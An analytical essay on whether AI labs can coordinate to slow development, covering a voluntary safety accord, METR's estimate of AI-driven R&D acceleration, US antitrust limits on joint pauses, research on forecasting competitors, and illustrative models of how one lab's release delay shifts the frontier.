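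The companies also agreed to watch for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI. The same day, he promised that the government would not limit AI development. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the accord's measures or had previously committed to them.

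The accord uses outside auditors, which makes it harder to sign and do nothing than it was under Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary code, which originally let companies assess themselves. But if an auditor finds a failure, the main consequence is a report to the company's own board, so a company with weak controls still has little to fear from joining.

The accord also covers more companies than Amodei's first step but requires less of them. An auditor needs enough access to tell whether a company's controls work. An evaluator with an employee's access could also notice problems that nobody had designed a control for, perhaps by reading internal messages or talking to a worried engineer.

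This difference affected how OpenAI described its November agreements. According to Mowshowitz, the company presented them as a way to keep its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's earlier promise. He thinks OpenAI may well have met the accord's weaker standard. A company can therefore use a shared rule as an excuse for retreating from a stronger promise it made to match a rival.

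The accord might also be why OpenAI followed through at all. It came between Altman's promise and the agreements, so the timing fits both explanations. If Google, Meta and xAI appoint auditors but never offer evaluators the access an employee has, that would suggest the accord influences labs more than Anthropic's example does.

### Did the pledges slow anyone down?

Less than two months after Amodei's essay, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative view that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

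ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted METR's finding with Amodei's calls to slow down. The contrast is a little unfair, because METR compared the period since October 2025 with earlier years, and most of the period since October came before Amodei's essay. Amodei had also named the acceleration as his first reason for wanting to slow down. The finding therefore supports his diagnosis but provides little evidence about whether Anthropic acted on it.

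At twice the old pace, a lab makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in 104 weeks. If a six-week delay, like the one Anthropic announced on November 30, stopped all progress while it lasted, the lab would still make 92 weeks' worth. To get back to the old pace by pausing alone, it would have to stop for half of every year.

Outsiders could not detect a six-week delay from test scores. METR's central estimate was 1.9 times the old rate, but Bot Mutiny gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A six-week halt would lower the 1.9 to about 1.7 over a year, well within that interval. The estimate also ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when other developers' models were included. Evaluators would need a lab's training schedule to tell whether it had slowed down, which is a strong reason to give them access to the lab.

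Rivals cannot rely on what a lab says about its own speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, it put its central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two but thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. A rival that relied on the public version would have been too confident that Anthropic was below its threshold. METR could not fully correct this impression because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster.

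The companies continued to launch products after the pledges, including on September 22, October 7 and November 9. But launches would reflect restraint only after a delay, because the companies had probably begun work on all these models before September. Amodei had also written that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

OpenAI did make some sacrifices. It postponed GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28, and Altman told CNBC the next day that pacing sometimes meant not training a model. OpenAI had also said it would not sell shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But the postponed model had failed OpenAI's own safety thresholds, which is enough to explain the delay without Amodei's essay.

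Seventy-nine days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced a delay in its own pretraining, the first step that clearly put his call into practice. Rivals had made similar statements within hours and matched part of his evaluator programme within about two months, with OpenAI signing up its evaluators before Anthropic changed its development schedule.

### How antitrust law keeps rivals talking in public

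Competing labs can't simply agree to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most such agreements, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons for them. Felstead warns that a joint pause could count as an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

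The risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause. Felstead analyses versions of a scheme in which a lab pauses if its model fails a safety test and other labs then pause work on similar models.

| Arrangement | Agreement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | None | Low |
| Each lab signs a contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Indirect | Intermediate |
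| The labs sign a pausing agreement | Direct | High |

The pause arrangement with the least legal risk is also the easiest to abandon. To make a pause hold, labs would want firm commitments, checks on each other and consequences for cheating. Each of those would help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed.

A lab could argue in court that the pause was necessary for safety, but the Supreme Court has rejected a similar defence. In that case, an association of engineers had banned its members from competing on price and claimed that such competition would endanger the public. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks a court might be more sympathetic to an AI lab, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any deal. Even so, the lab would risk years of litigation and damages of three times the harm. Felstead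 argues that fear of such lawsuits may deter even joint safety testing and the sharing of information.

Antitrust law helps to explain why the September exchange consisted of separate public announcements. Amodei announced what Anthropic would do and urged others to do the same, and Altman announced what OpenAI would do. US courts do not treat similar behaviour by competitors as an illegal agreement without further evidence. The companies also had ordinary reasons to speak publicly, such as impressing employees, customers and politicians.

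Public statements can still carry antitrust risk. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons. Its chief executive had explained on a public call with investors how the company would set prices if its only rival cooperated, and the commission treated this as an invitation to collude. Anthropic's statement that it expected to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did so is also a conditional offer to competitors. Regulators may well treat slowing down for safety differently from raising coupon prices, but a cautious lawyer would prefer an unconditional promise.

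Competitors have more freedom when they address the government, because US courts generally protect joint lobbying. That may be one reason the text Amodei signed with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta was a request to Washington rather than a promise among the signatories.

Amodei puts more weight on the law than Altman does. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. According to ABC News, Altman said that OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Both claims can be true, because a lab can admit evaluators on its own but needs other labs to agree to a common limit on the pace of development.

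The evaluators could offer a partial workaround. METR has separate arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could publicly confirm that each had slowed down without either company showing the other its plans. METR's findings about one company would not oblige the other to pause. If the companies added such an obligation, they would move to the intermediate level of risk in the table.

Governments could reduce the risk further. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several respondents asked that it protect AI safety work. Felstead argues that a law requiring every developer to stop at certain thresholds would be a cleaner solution, because developers who obey a law are not conspiring.

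Labs can compare how fast their models are improving more easily than they can agree to slow down. On December 8, Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were sharing data on their models' rate of improvement, but disagreed about how to measure it and when to slow down.

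## How well competitors' reactions can be predicted

Antitrust law discourages labs from asking each other how they would respond to a delay, so a lab considering one has to forecast its rivals' responses. Managers in other industries seldom make such forecasts, and experts who rely on their own judgement do little better than chance.

### How often managers think about reactions

For Montgomery, Moore and Urbany's *Reasoning About Competitive Reactions* (2003), business students interviewed 101 managers who had recently changed a price or launched a product. The students asked the managers what they had considered at the time and what they would ask themselves if they made a similar decision today.

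Most managers mentioned competitors, but mainly their past actions. Only 5% of those who had changed a price, and 2% of those who had launched a product, said they had considered how competitors would react. When they imagined making the decision again, the figures rose to 18% and 5%.

Montgomery and colleagues then questioned 47 executives who were playing Markstrat, the business game that Debruyne and colleagues also used. A company's results in Markstrat always depend on what other companies do. Even so, only 17% of the executives mentioned competitors' reactions when considering a price cut, 4% when choosing a market to enter, and none when considering more advertising.

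Some of these managers may have thought about competitors' reactions without mentioning them. But when Montgomery and colleagues showed the results to 96 other managers, including specialists in tracking competitors, the managers rated the results as fairly consistent with their own experience. Asked for an explanation, 58% said that nobody could resolve the uncertainty about competitors, and 81% pointed to company culture, such as the need to justify decisions internally. Only 2% said that competitors had little effect on one another.

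Managers also miss many reactions after they happen, which makes it hard to learn from experience. In a simulation by Clark and Montgomery (1996), managers failed to notice 79% of their competitors' reactions.

Companies that do respond tend to keep the decision simple. Brown's *McKinsey on Responding to Competition* quotes a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey in which companies generally considered three or fewer responses. About half looked no further than one round of countermoves, and the most common response was the most obvious one, such as answering a price cut with a price cut. Brown objects that McKinsey sells the kind of analysis these companies skipped, and wants evidence that it improves results.

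If labs decide the same way, models that assume they reason many moves ahead will often predict wrongly. A rival's existing plans may be a better starting point. In McKinsey's *How companies can understand competitors' moves*, 82% of respondents described their company's largest strategic move of the past year as a logical next step. That figure probably overstates how predictable the moves were, because executives can easily see their own company's strategy as logical afterwards. But o3-mini and GPT-5.2 fit the pattern, since OpenAI had planned both before the capability jumps that seemed to prompt them.

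A manager who doesn't know a rival's plans may also think the rival is acting irrationally. John Horn, who wrote *Predicting your competitor's reaction* (2009) with Kevin Coyne, cites a more recent survey in *Inside the Competitor's Mindset*, in which the median respondent thought competitors acted irrationally 26% to 50% of the time. Horn thinks the respondents are mistaken. A lab that considers a rival's launch reckless may not know what the rival's safety tests found or how badly the rival needs the revenue.

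### Game theorists, role-players and analogies

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), the forecasting researcher Kesten Green tested whether any method predicts such decisions well. Participants predicted what the parties would decide in six real conflicts they were unlikely to recognise, and Green compared their predictions with the actual decisions. Participants chose from a list of possible decisions, so random guessing would have been right 27% of the time.

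Some participants, mostly students, used their unaided judgement. Twenty-one game theorists used whatever approach they liked. Other participants, also mostly students, acted out the conflict in groups, each playing one of the people involved, and Green treated each group's decision as a forecast. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
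|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest over government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Proposed distribution deal | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| American football pay dispute | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
| Steel company's investment | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
| Drug company and a harmful drug | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 |

The game theorists did better than unaided judgement because of the conflict over the harmful drug. In the other five conflicts, they were right 28% of the time, compared with 27% for unaided judgement, according to *Role Play Works*. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) covered eight conflicts. In those, game theorists were right 31% of the time, students using unaided judgement 32% and role-players 62%.

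The drug case is the closest to a lab's decision about a dangerous model. A company's directors had to decide what to do about Panalba, an antibiotic that harmed some patients, and no patients took part. The directors acted in the company's own interest, which may be why game theorists predicted their decision so well. Game theorists might therefore predict a lab's release decision better than their average score suggests, though one case is very little evidence.

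Imagining oneself in the rival's place doesn't seem to help much. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) asked 27 naval postgraduates and 103 other students to think about how each party would see a conflict before predicting the parties' decisions, and their accuracy did not improve. When groups acted out the same nine conflicts, 60% of their decisions were correct. People thinking alone may struggle to anticipate how each side will respond to the other's offers and threats.

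Experts predict more accurately when they work systematically from similar cases. *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) tested a method in which experts describe past conflicts that resemble the current one and rate how similar they are. An administrator then turns their answers into a forecast. These forecasts were right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for unaided experts. Accuracy was 60% among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, although they may also have known more to begin with.

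The choice of analogies can determine the forecast. Green and Armstrong applied forecasting by analogy to what they called the global warming "alarm". In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, Gelman (2013) liked the general approach but found its execution "disturbingly flawed". Calling the case an alarm invites comparison with false alarms. Someone forecasting how labs will respond to a delay could choose CVS's decision to stop selling tobacco, which its rivals kept selling, or facial recognition, where Amazon followed IBM's restraint within two days.

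The comparison between methods has weaknesses too. Green invited 558 game theorists, and those who took part spent about 40 minutes on each conflict. Student judges rated how much the participants' explanations showed them using game theory, and the average was only 2.2 out of 10, so the study tested the forecasting of game theorists more than the value of game theory itself. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argues that the design favoured game theory, but he was not a neutral critic because he had supplied much of Green's data on role-play.

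The later studies also reused some of the earlier conflicts, so the repeated scores of around 60% are not fully independent. Most of the conflicts were negotiations or meetings, where people influenced each other until they reached a decision, whereas labs respond to a rival's delay separately. Anyone staging a role-play of the labs' responses would also have to guess at facts the real executives know.

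Role-play has helped predict competition at least once. Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, had its executives play the managers of rival generators. The executives ignored the result because it conflicted with their beliefs about the market, but a manager later told Green that the exercise had "foretold the future". This is encouraging for a lab that wants to try role-play, but people are more likely to report such exercises when the forecast comes true.

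### What a forecast about AI labs has to beat

Random guessing is too easy a standard for judging forecasts about labs. So far, always predicting that rivals would not delay a release in response to another lab's delay would have been right almost every time. If that rule were right nine times in ten, even a perfect forecaster would beat it only once in ten delays. Because there are so few delays to forecast, it could take years to show that any method is better.

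It can also be hard to establish what happened. If a prediction market had opened in early August 2026 on whether Anthropic would pause any training that month, traders would reasonably have bet on "no" until Anthropic disclosed its pause on the last day. A bet that Anthropic would pause in response to OpenAI would probably still have been wrong.

A good question therefore names an act that outsiders can see. One example is whether OpenAI or Google will publicly postpone a training run before Anthropic resumes pretraining, and give Anthropic's delay as a reason. A "no" would not rule out a private pause, but everyone could agree on the answer.

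### A three-month delay, worked through

Suppose the leading developer, A, has a finished model and announces on its planned launch date that it will wait three months to release it. Its nearest rival, B, is two months from releasing an equally capable model. If B keeps to its schedule, A's three-month wait delays public access to a model this capable by only two months.

B could instead match the delay by waiting three months longer than planned, or exploit it by finishing a month early. The probabilities below are invented, but "ignore" is the most likely response, as it is in the record.

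| B's response | Probability | B releases after | A releases after | Frontier moves by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches | 10% | 5 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Ignores | 65% | 2 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| Exploits | 25% | 1 month | 3 months | 1 month |

The expected shift is 0.10 × 3 + 0.65 × 2 + 0.25 × 1, or 1.85 months. B could also use the delay to win over A's customers, but that wouldn't change the date unless B released its model sooner.

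B doesn't have to match A's full delay. If B waits just one extra month, both labs release after three months, which delays the frontier by the full three. A longer wait by B would not delay it further, at least for this model.

In the next table, the gap between the labs changes but the probabilities stay the same. If B also has a finished model, it can exploit the delay just by releasing on time.

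| B is behind by | Shift if B ignores the delay | Extra shift if B matches | Expected shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 0 months | 3 months | 0.30 months |
| 1 month | 1 month | 2 months | 0.95 months |
| 2 months | 2 months | 1 month | 1.85 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 0 months | 2.75 months |
| 4 months | 3 months | 0 months | 3.00 months |

A lab with a four-month lead can delay the frontier by three months on its own, but a lab that is level with its rival can barely delay it unless the rival also holds back. Anthropic was closer to being level with Mythos Preview, since GPT-5.5 gave the public similar hacking ability about a month later.

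For the same reason, A gains little by extending its delay beyond its lead. If A waits six months instead of three, and B would match the full six, the expected shift in the frontier rises only from 1.85 months to 2.15. A would give up three more months of sales to move the frontier by about nine more days.

#### Whether to explain the delay

B's response also depends on what A tells it. With a two-month gap, the expected shift is two months, plus the probability that B matches, minus the probability that B exploits. The probabilities are illustrative.

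| What A does | B matches | B ignores | B exploits | Expected shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delays secretly | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.00 months |
| Announces the delay without a reason | 5% | 60% | 35% | 1.70 months |
| Gives a reason that B can't check | 10% | 65% | 25% | 1.85 months |
| Publishes tests that B can repeat | 30% | 55% | 15% | 2.15 months |

An announcement therefore delays the frontier more than secrecy does only if it makes B more likely to match than to exploit. A vague announcement may be the worst choice, because B learns of the opportunity but gets no reason for caution. Publishing the tests could also help B make its own model safer even if B keeps to its schedule, a benefit the table leaves out.

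#### Adding a third lab

Suppose another rival, C, is also two months behind, and that B and C respond independently with the original probabilities. The chance that at least one of them hurries is 44%, and the chance that both match is only 1%. The expected shift falls from 1.85 months to 1.57. C would make no difference if it were four months behind, because it could not release before A even if it hurried.

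A third lab also weakens the case for explaining the delay. If the two rivals decide independently, publishing the tests gives an expected shift of 1.81 months, less than the 2.00 months from a secret delay. But if the tests lead B and C to make the same choice, the expected shift stays at 2.15 months. This might happen if the tests reveal a danger in all three labs' models, or if a government sees the results and presses both rivals to wait.

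All these figures measure only when a model reaches the public, not whether the lab that releases it first is as careful as A.

### What should change the forecast

The next table starts from the original example, with one rival two months behind and an expected shift of 1.85 months, and changes one thing at a time.

| New information | Expected shift |
|---|---|
| B's model is already finished | 0.30 months |
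| B is four months behind | 3.00 months |
| B postpones its launch by at least a month | 3.00 months |
| B brings its launch forward by a month | 1.00 month |
| A ends its delay after one month | 1.00 month |
| Another independent rival is also two months behind | 1.57 months |
| B finds the same danger in its own model, so matching rises to 30% and exploiting falls to 15% | 2.15 months |
| B's chief executive praises the delay but keeps the launch date | 1.85 months |

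Learning how far B is behind can change the forecast more than learning most things about B's attitude. When B is between one and three months behind, a one-month error in estimating the gap changes the expected shift by about 0.9 months. If matching becomes 20 percentage points more likely and ignoring 20 points less likely, the original shift grows by only 0.2 months.

The gap between labs is hard to see from outside. According to SmartCompany, more than 60% of businesses in a McKinsey survey followed competitors' innovations through sources such as news reports and industry groups, while 22% took competitors' products apart. A lab can test a rival's released models thoroughly, but those tests don't show how close its next model is. The rival's hiring, its early customer trials and reports from its testers may be more useful.

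Outside evaluators such as METR could know more, but they can't freely share what they learn. If the labs and their antitrust lawyers agreed, an evaluator could tell lab A only whether any rival was within three months of releasing a similar model. If none was, A could expect its whole delay to postpone the arrival of such a model, without having to predict anyone's reaction.
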